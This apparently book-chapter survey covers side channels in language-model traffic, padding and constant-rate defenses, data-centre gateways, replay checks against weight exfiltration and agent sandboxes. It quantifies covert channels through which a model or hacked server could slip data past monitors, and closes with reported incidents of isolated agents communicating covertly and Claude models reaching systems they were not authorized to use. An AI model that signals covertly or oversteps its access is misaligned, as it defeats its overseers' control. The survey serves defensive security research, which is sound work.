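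*Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) showed that timing reveals more about a conversation when a model uses speculative decoding or similar methods, which generate predictable text faster. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 was equally fast on easy and hard requests, but the April 2024 version was twice as fast on easy ones. In tests of five such methods on open models, timing alone distinguished medical conversations from programming ones 89.5% to 99.8% of the time after several exchanges. On ChatGPT's website, the timing and sizes of the packets in a single answer distinguished the same two topics about 80% of the time and identified which of ten languages the answer was in 49% of the time.

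Turning off streaming doesn't solve the problem, because a model needs roughly the same time for each token, so the total response time reveals how long the answer is. In *Time Will Tell*, Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024) asked models to classify texts and explain their decisions, and found that the explanations tended to be longer for some classes than for others. By timing GPT-4o over the internet, they identified the class in 74.7% of cases. Translations also differ in length, because some languages need more tokens than others for the same sentence. Zhang et al. used response times and message lengths over a series of requests to identify the target language, with an average precision of 76% to 83%, depending on the model.

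### Whisper Leak

In *Whisper Leak*, the largest test of commercial services, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) asked whether an eavesdropper could pick out conversations on one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering. They wrote 100 versions of a question about it, sent each version 100 times to 28 models, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers on the packet sizes and the time between packets for 80 of the versions, then tested them on the other 20.

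A classifier scores 100% in the study if it ranks every target conversation above every unrelated one, and random guessing scores about 50%. The best classifier scored at least 97% on 17 of the 28 models. The lowest result was 71%, for one of Amazon's models. Packet sizes revealed more than timing on most models, but classifiers using timing alone still scored up to 85%.

McDonald and Bar Or also projected that, if only one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering, an eavesdropper on any of 17 models could catch a fifth of those conversations with no false alarms. The test was too small to support this claim. Even a classifier that raised no false alarms on all 11,716 unrelated questions could have a true false-alarm rate as high as 1 in 3,900, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, 10,000 unrelated conversations would cause about 2.6 false alarms for every 0.2 target conversations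 caught, and only 7% of alarms would be correct. The researchers advise reading the projection conservatively.

They then tested three defenses. Overheads marked with an asterisk are estimates that assume 0 to 36 characters of padding on a 95-byte packet and a model that produces 50 tokens per second.

| Defense | Model | Score before | Score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | GPT-4o mini on Microsoft Azure | 97.5% | 92.9% | 19% more data* |
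| Sending tokens in groups of five | GPT-4o mini at OpenAI | 98.2% | 94.8% | Up to 80 ms of delay* |
| Injecting dummy packets at random | GPT-4o mini at OpenAI | 98.1% | 93.3% | 2 to 3 times the traffic |

The padding result comes from a live service, while the other two come from simulations on recorded traffic. The defenses also worked unusually poorly for GPT-4o mini. In the simulation, sending tokens in groups of five removed most of the risk for most of the other models. Some services that already grouped tokens were still vulnerable. The attack scored 99% on one of Alibaba's Qwen models, which sent about 4 tokens per packet, 91% on Claude 3 Haiku, which sent 6, and 84% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sent about 18.

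Dummy packets gave equally uneven results. For Grok 3 mini, they cut the score based on packet sizes from 90% to 72%, but for Gemini 1.5 Flash, they barely changed the score based on timing.

### What the services deployed

McDonald and Bar Or began warning the companies in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI responded in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other companies declined to act, and several never replied. OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral chose random padding much like Cloudflare's, which leaves the timing unchanged. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, the padding is on by default, but developers who trust their network can switch it off to save bandwidth.

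Microsoft considers the remaining risk on Azure no longer practical. That judgment is reasonable for mass surveillance, even with a score of 92.9%. In the main experiment, the classifier scored 93.4% on GPT-4o mini on Azure without padding. If an eavesdropper had tuned it to catch a tenth of the target conversations, and there were 10,000 other conversations for each target, only 2.3% of the conversations it flagged would have been targets. The two experiments aren't strictly comparable, however, and an eavesdropper who watches one person can combine evidence from many conversations.

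Padding also protects only the connection that carries it. Many companies build their own chatbots on top of OpenAI's or another firm's model. Their software removes the padding from the stream it receives and forwards the unpadded tokens to the user. In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined seven common ways of deploying a model and found full defenses in only one, the chatbots that large companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run themselves. An observer of those chatbots' traffic sees only packets of several thousand bytes. On a chatbot that the researchers built on GPT-4o, a classifier identified with 92% accuracy which of ten medical topics a conversation was about. Adding up to 20% dummy packets lowered accuracy by only about 2% on average.

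Zhang and colleagues also reconstructed whole conversations, counting an attempt as a success if the result was at least 50% similar to the original. By that measure, 95% of attempts succeeded. In the medical test, however, the example prompts the attack started from were already 94% similar in meaning to the victim's, so the 95% figure exaggerates how much private text the traffic revealed.

Stronger padding can keep packet sizes from revealing what a user asked. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an observer could identify which of 50 medical questions a user had asked. With speculative decoding, correctly drafted tokens are sent together in one packet, so packet sizes show which parts of the answer were easy to predict. For the decoding method that leaked most, random padding of up to 48 bytes reduced accuracy from 100% to 27%. Padding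 every packet to 1,024 bytes reduced it to 2%, the same as guessing.

Padding to the fixed size multiplied the text in each packet by 230, but whole packets grow much less because they also contain formatting. With 264 bytes of formatting, as in DeepSeek's programming interface, a packet becomes about 4.8 times as large. At 50 packets per second, this uses about half a megabit per second, far less than a video call. Grouping was less effective. When Wei and colleagues combined the output of 20 steps at a time, which makes the text appear in bursts, they could still identify 52% of the questions for the leakiest method.

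Models without such defenses still leak information through their encrypted traffic. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) ran ten open models on their own server and recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges. From packet sizes, directions and timing, they identified the model with 97.7% accuracy and which of six kinds of prompt it had received with 76.7% accuracy.

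### The price of a constant-rate stream

A service could instead send equal packets at equal intervals. If no token is ready, it sends a dummy, and if several are ready, the extra ones wait. Carlini and Nasr used their measured response times to calculate how much delay and traffic this would add. Sending one token every 10 milliseconds would add almost no delay but 50% to 300% more traffic. Sending one every 80 milliseconds would add less than 10% to the traffic and delay each token by 4 to 13 milliseconds. They concluded that the method would completely stop their attacks.

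Sending dummy packets only while the answer is streaming would not stop an attack based on answer length, because the stream still ends when the answer does. To hide the length as well, the service has to keep sending dummies until it has sent as many packets as the longest allowed answer needs.

The following estimate compares the options for answers of 100 tokens and 1,000 tokens, the maximum. It assumes the model averages 50 tokens per second and each streamed packet is 300 bytes. The constant-rate streams send 40 packets per second, slightly fewer than the model can fill, so that the queue rarely runs empty.

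| Method | Short answer: last word arrives | Short answer: data sent | Long answer: last word arrives | Long answer: data sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stream | 2 s | 30 kB | 20 s | 300 kB |
| Constant rate, stops with the answer | 2.5 s | 30 kB | 25 s | 300 kB |
| Constant rate, always 1,000 packets | 2.5 s | 300 kB | 25 s | 300 kB |
| Whole answer in one fixed-size message after 25 s | 25 s | 8 kB | 25 s | 8 kB |

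Hiding the length of the short answer takes 900 dummy packets, nine times the original traffic, but adds only half a second of delay. The long answer takes five seconds longer and needs no dummy packets. Its text still appears about seven times as fast as a typical person reads.

The timing of the user's next question can still reveal the length of an answer. A follow-up sent after ten seconds suggests that the answer was short, so the stream has to continue for the whole session and the user's software has to disguise outgoing questions too. At 40 packets per second, an hour of answers and dummy packets comes to 43 MB. At an assumed price of 5 cents per gigabyte, that hour costs the service about a fifth of a cent per user, so bandwidth is a weak reason for a text service to reject constant-rate streaming. Software compatibility is a better reason, since Zhang and colleagues found that even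 padding requires changes that popular chatbot software doesn't support. The packets must also leave on time however busy the model's server is, which may require separate equipment to send them.

All of these streams protect the user from an eavesdropper. An oracle's operators also have to worry about timing signals that reach the reader, whose screen shows exactly when each real word arrives. The method in the last row of the table removes that signal by holding every answer until the same moment, so the short answer takes 25 seconds instead of 2.

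### Accidental leaks and deliberate signals

A classifier's accuracy sets a lower limit on how much information the traffic leaks. If the ten medical topics in *NetEcho* were equally common, identifying them with 92% accuracy would require at least 2.7 bits of information per conversation. The true leak could be much larger, because a better classifier might extract more from the same packets. In *Whisper Leak*, accuracy on one model kept rising with more training data.

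The limit holds only under the conditions tested. Carlini and Nasr trained a classifier on GPT-3.5's timing. After about a month, the classifier's accuracy suddenly fell to chance, probably because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model. An attacker could have collected new data and retrained it.

A classifier's failure is weak evidence that a service's traffic leaks no information. When Carlini and Nasr first tried to tell two requests to Claude 3 Opus apart, they were right only 60% of the time, because the server sometimes put several tokens into one packet. They then used the packet sizes to work out how many tokens each packet held, corrected the timing, and reached 100%.

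These experiments also measured models that weren't trying to signal. A model that deliberately chooses its answer lengths can send almost 10 bits per answer if it may write anything from 1 to 1,000 tokens, because random padding doesn't stop an observer from counting the packets. Sending tokens in groups of five still allows 7.6 bits. The model could also signal through word length. If it writes 500 tokens that average either four or six characters, an observer can tell which it chose about 98% of the time, even with random padding of up to 36 characters.

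A test that looks for questions about money laundering would detect none of this. Limiting deliberate signals requires counting everything an observer could distinguish, as the bounds for deliberate senders do. 1,000 equal-sized packets sent on a fixed schedule look the same to an observer who sees only the network, whichever answer the model chooses.

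## Design studies for agents and whole data centres

Sending packets of equal size on a fixed schedule can hide one conversation from an eavesdropper. A data centre is harder to secure because it carries a huge number of conversations at once, and the sender may be a dishonest operator or a hacked server. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a gateway for this case and estimated how much information could still leak through it.

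The gateway is meant to check compliance with future agreements on AI. One party, the prover, runs the data centre and wants to show that it did only the work it declared. The other party, the verifier, might be a foreign government. The gateway can't stop the prover from running secret work, but it is designed to keep the results from getting out.

### A gateway that neither side has to trust

All traffic in and out passes through the gateway, which does three things:

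1. It rewrites every part of a packet's header that the sender could have chosen freely.
2. It holds packets in a buffer and releases them on a fixed schedule.
3. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the contents and sends only the hash to the verifier.

Headers carry addresses and control numbers, and internet standards let the sender pick some of these numbers. A customer who chooses between port 5000 and port 5001 sends one bit per connection, or about 10 MB a day at 1,000 connections per second. When the data center opens a connection, it typically has 28,232 ports to choose from, so its choice can carry almost 15 bits.

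These numbers have to be random. Fixing them in advance would close the channel, but outsiders could then predict some of them and hijack connections. Whoever picks random numbers, however, could hide a message in them. Cankaya and colleagues solve this with a coin-flip protocol. Each side commits to a secret number, then both reveal their numbers and the gateway combines the two with XOR. The result is random if at least one side chose at random. The two sides prepare these values in bulk so that packets aren't delayed.

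Optical splitters, which need no power or software, give each side a copy of the signal in the gateway's cables. Each side can then check that the gateway used the agreed numbers and sent nothing extra, without trusting a chip that the other side may have tampered with.

For an audit, the verifier picks a stored hash, and the prover must send the data behind it to a secure facility that repeats the computation. If enough of these checks succeed, the cluster can't have had much spare time for undeclared work. The prover has to keep its outgoing data for as long as the agreement requires. For a site with 100,000 GPUs, the paper's estimate is up to 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives to store that much would cost about €22.5 million, which is less than 1% of the cost of such a site.

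The audit can also leak customers' answers to the verifier. If each hash covers a single token, the verifier can hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens in advance and recover the answers by looking up the audit's hashes in that list. Putting at least ten tokens in each packet, or hashing 100 packets together, makes this guessing infeasible.

An oracle's operators could use a simpler version of the gateway. They would own and trust it, so they could generate the random numbers themselves and would not need the splitters.

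### How much still gets through

Cankaya and colleagues consider three remaining channels. The first is the timing and order of packets. In a 10-millisecond window, a 100-gigabit link can carry a billion bits, which is 625,000 packets of 200 bytes. If the sender can choose how many packets to send in each window, the count can carry up to log₂ 625,000 bits, or about 19. At 100 windows a second, that is about 1,900 bits per second.

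Packet order can carry far more, because the prover controls all the connections and can choose how to interleave them. If 1,000 connections each send one packet per window, the packets can leave in 1,000! orders, which can encode about 8,500 bits per window, or 850,000 bits per second.

The gateway can close both channels by sending a fixed number of packets per connection in every window, in an order that it sets. Like any constant-rate stream, this requires dummy packets. A model that produces a token every 30 milliseconds fills only one window in three, so two-thirds of the packets would be dummies.

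The sender can still signal by opening and closing connections. The paper gives no figure for this leak, but it could be larger than the one from packet counts. If the sender can hold each finished connection open for up to an extra second, it can choose among 100 windows in which to close it, which conveys 6.6 bits. A site that closes 1,000 connections a second could leak 6,600 bits per second, unless the gateway also controls when connections close.

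The second channel is the text of the answers. A dishonest server can hide data in its choice of words, and Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token would survive the best published check. For a site with 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, the leak is

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second.

A 1 TB model is 8 trillion bits, so stealing it would take 200,000 seconds, or 2.3 days. Without the check, each token could carry up to about 17 bits, and the theft would take 20 minutes.

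The third channel is faked hardware failures. A failure cuts off a reply, and a sender that can choose where to cut off a reply of up to 8,000 tokens conveys about 13 bits (log₂ 8,000). At one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, a site with 200,000 GPUs would have 96 failures a day, which gives 96 × 13 = 1,248 bits, or roughly 1 kilobit a day. This leaves out the choice of which GPU fails. An accomplice with a request running on every GPU could learn another 17.6 bits from each failure, for a total of about 3 kilobits a day.

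The gateway could also fake some failures to add noise to the signal. Like the random vetoes in Moskowitz and Kang's database, the fake failures would deny honest users some answers.

Several of the inputs are deliberately pessimistic:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Active GPUs | 200,000 | Worst case, a very large site at full capacity |
| Speed per GPU | 2,000 tokens per second | Close to the speed reported for DeepSeek's servers |
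| Replies the sender controls | All | Worst case |
| Hidden information | 0.1 bits per token | Upper limit measured on one model |
| Packet size | 200 bytes | One token per packet, the least efficient format |
| Failure rate | One per 50,000 GPU-hours | Meta's training of Llama 3, not inference |

The result for hidden text depends heavily on the first and third rows. If the site ran at half capacity and the sender controlled 1% of the replies, the leak would fall to 200,000 bits per second, and stealing the same model would take about 15 months. Hidden text would still leak far more data than faked failures.

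Cankaya and colleagues have not tested the gateway in hardware. Their Python simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a single link at the edge of a data center typically runs at 100 gigabits per second. Other engineers have built devices that rewrite headers at that speed, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to take a small team a few months. Their estimates assume that the tapped cables are the only way out, so the building needs shielding against radio and power-line signals. The design does not limit covert messages coming in.

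### Replaying a model's answers

The figure of 0.1 bits per token comes from *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025), which describes a method for catching a hacked server that smuggles out a model's weights. The method relies on a language model's random choices coming from a seed, a starting number for its random-number generator. Anyone who knows the model, the prompt and the seed can work out which token the server should have produced at each point.

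Many servers choose a token by adding a random number from the seed to the model's score for each candidate and picking the highest total. Suppose the totals for the next word are 7.314 for "Queens", 7.312 for "New" and 4.1 for "Brooklyn". The server should output "Queens". Rounding could explain an output of "New", because totals from two correctly run machines can differ by a few thousandths, but it can't explain "Brooklyn", whose total is more than 3 lower.

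The check has four steps:

1. A trusted system records every prompt, reply and seed.
2. A separate, isolated server picks some of these records at random.
3. It runs a trusted copy of the model once over the prompt and the complete reply, which gives the scores at every position, and adds the random numbers from the seed.
4. For each token in the reply, it estimates how likely the token was to win if the scores contained small random errors, and flags the token if this likelihood is below a threshold.

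Step 3 takes much less server time than generating the reply again, because the server can process all the tokens at once. Rinberg and colleagues put the throughput gain at 3 to 10 times. The random sample can also be small. If 1% of replies contain hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

A server can avoid a flag only by choosing among the tokens that the check accepts. It can send one bit when there are two such tokens and nothing when there is only one. In the experiments, only about 2% of tokens left any choice. This share depends on how the model runs. When the researchers sent GPT-4o mini the same prompt and seed 1,000 times, about 5% of the points in the replies had more than one continuation. For Llama-3.1-8B on a machine they controlled, the figure was 0.2%.

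A second test classifies each flagged token by how highly the model ranked it before the random numbers were applied. Tokens in the top 8 count as "suspicious" and the rest as "dangerous". A server that avoids dangerous tokens can send at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits with each suspicious one.

Rinberg and colleagues tested four models on 500 prompts from real conversations. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check limited hidden information to less than 0.5% of the maximum. The model has 151,936 possible tokens, so the maximum is 17.2 bits per token and the limit is 0.086 bits, which Cankaya and colleagues round up to 0.1. Rinberg and colleagues give the false-alarm rate as below 1% in one place and as 0.01% in another.

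According to Rinberg and colleagues, the check slows a theft at least 200-fold, so a theft that would have taken one day would take more than 200 days. Cankaya and colleagues use the same limit but estimate under three days, because their hypothetical site produces so much text that its unchecked replies could carry 73 TB a day.

The two designs depend on each other. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the attacker has no side channels such as timing or power, and Cankaya and colleagues' gateway is meant to close the timing channel. Cankaya and colleagues need the replay check because their gateway leaves the text of the replies unchanged. The check also requires that the attacker can't choose the seed. Otherwise the server could try seeds until an honest computation produced the attacker's message.

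For an oracle, the method has a more basic limit. It detects a server that departs from the model's computation, but if the model itself picks words to send a signal, the trusted copy will pick the same words and the reply will pass. Rinberg and colleagues say their scheme offers no defense when a model reveals its own weights as intended behavior. Only restricting the answers, for example to a short list of allowed ones, limits what the model itself can convey. *DiFR* (2025), a companion paper, uses a similar comparison to check that a provider ran the promised model with the promised precision and settings, a task that suits the method better.

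### Honest mismatches and patient attackers

Rinberg and colleagues left open how many flagged tokens should trigger an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found that this choice matters a great deal. On four models, 0.4% to 1.75% of the tokens from honest servers differed from the replay. Because a reply contains many tokens, 41% to 87% of honest replies had at least one mismatch.

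They first tried raising an alarm at the first dangerous token. Within 250 replies, this rule raised a false alarm on at least 98% of honest streams. It also missed every attack by a server that didn't know the seed, because that server always chose highly ranked tokens, which count as suspicious rather than dangerous.

Their own method collects evidence over many replies and gives more weight to mismatches that rounding can't easily explain. It keeps a score that starts at 1. Suppose one kind of mismatch appears in 10% of honest replies. The method might multiply the score by 5.5 when a reply contains that mismatch and by 0.5 when it doesn't. For honest traffic the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score doesn't tend to grow. If the mismatch appears in half of all replies, the score typically passes 200 after about eleven replies.

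An alarm set at 200 has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever going off on honest traffic, however long the monitoring lasts. Uncertainty about the honest mismatch rate raises this limit to 1 in 100. The guarantee holds only while the prompts, model and software resemble those used for calibration, so operators may have to recalibrate after an update.

The new method caught every attack by a server that didn't know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 replies. A server that knows the seed is harder to catch, because it can tell where two totals are nearly equal and hide its data only there:

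| Model | Hidden bits per token | Attacks caught within 250 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.026 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.030 | 0% |

The last row concerns the same model as the 0.5% limit, so an actual attack reached about a third of that theoretical limit without detection. This suggests that 0.1 bits per token is not wildly pessimistic. At Cankaya and colleagues' hypothetical site, moving 1 TB at this rate would take about eight days, but the monitor would have far more than 250 replies to examine.

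Small secrets are a more serious problem. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a 256-bit encryption key takes about 8,400 tokens, or 17 replies of 500 tokens. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also conclude that rates this low may slow the theft of a whole model enough, but don't protect small secrets.

Removing the rounding differences would help more than a better alarm. If the data center used batch-invariant software, which is now only slightly slower in the best systems, an exact replay could reject every mismatch. Alternatively, Cankaya and colleagues suggest that the cluster could send the gateway its scores for about 50 candidate tokens, and the gateway could make the final random choice. They estimate this would add less than 0.02% to the time per token. Enough added randomness could hide the rounding differences, though Cankaya and colleagues haven't tested whether the answers would stay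 as good.

### Limits on outbound bandwidth

Companies can also limit how much data of any kind leaves their secure systems. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced preliminary limits on data leaving the environments that hold its model weights. Because the weights are very large, stealing them takes far more bandwidth than most legitimate users need, and unusual traffic can trigger a block. In a longer report on the same measures, Anthropic described the limits as more experimental than its other controls and as a step toward keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, should that become necessary. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists the limits first among its notable security controls.

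The company doesn't say in its descriptions how strict the limits are or how much they slow down normal work. It does say that setting them had the benefit of forcing it to find out how data was leaving its systems.

Lowering the limit on outbound bandwidth slows the theft of a model but also delays legitimate transfers. At 100 megabits per second, stealing a 2 TB model takes 44 hours, and an employee sending out a 50 GB data set waits 67 minutes. At 1 megabit per second, the theft takes six months, but the employee waits more than four days.

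A company that serves many customers can't set a very low bandwidth limit on the connections that carry replies. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 100,000 GPUs may send 40 GB per second, mostly formatting around the tokens, so a terabyte would leave every 25 seconds in normal operation. Bandwidth limits are therefore more useful on internal and administrative connections, while customer traffic needs a check on its contents.

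### Agents that act through a gateway

An oracle sends out one answer at a time, but an agent also searches the web, writes files and sends messages, and each action can carry a signal. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system that gives agents no direct access to files, networks or other programs. Before an agent starts, it must submit a manifest listing what its task requires. The system then creates only the matching functions, such as fetching data from one approved website. A separate gateway carries out the approved requests and holds the passwords, which the agent never sees.

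The threat model includes an agent that an attacker has completely taken over. Zhao and colleagues name four ways in which it could still signal: the timing of its requests, the size of its outputs, whether it makes a request at all, and its choice among acceptable wordings. They propose a countermeasure for each:

- The system collects requests and sends them out in fixed time windows.
- The gateway sends outputs in blocks of a fixed size and fills incomplete blocks with random data.
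- Rate limits cap the number of requests.
- For sensitive work, outputs must follow a template or come from a list of permitted values.

In *AgenticOS*, Zhao and colleagues state that covert channels "cannot be completely eliminated". They aim to reduce these channels to a low rate that operators can estimate and monitor. *AgenticOS* is a concept without measurements, so it doesn't show how low that rate would be.

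Suppose an agent may make at most one request per window, chooses from ten kinds of request, and sends one to four blocks. Including silence, it has 1 + 10 × 4 = 41 options per window, enough to convey 5.4 bits. With one-second windows it could send about 460,000 bits a day, not counting anything hidden in the contents. One-minute windows cut this to 7,700 bits, but each request then waits an average of 30 seconds, which adds 50 minutes to a task with 100 requests made one after another.

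Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that fixed windows can increase delay and that their extra layers make each request slower than an ordinary system call. Some of the functions also let an agent ask for the time and fetch outside data, so its computation can depend on more than its original instructions.

All these designs assume that the gateway is the only way out, and recent incidents show that this assumption can fail in ordinary ways. In August 2026 the independent evaluator METR found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated over an unsanctioned message board. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models under evaluation gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The models had reached the internet because another company's test environment was misconfigured.

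An open connection of this kind makes the subtler channels irrelevant. At 1 megabit per second, it carries in one second what Cankaya and colleagues' faked failures would take more than two years to carry. Operators therefore gain more by first checking that the agents can't reach one another or the internet than by padding their packets.
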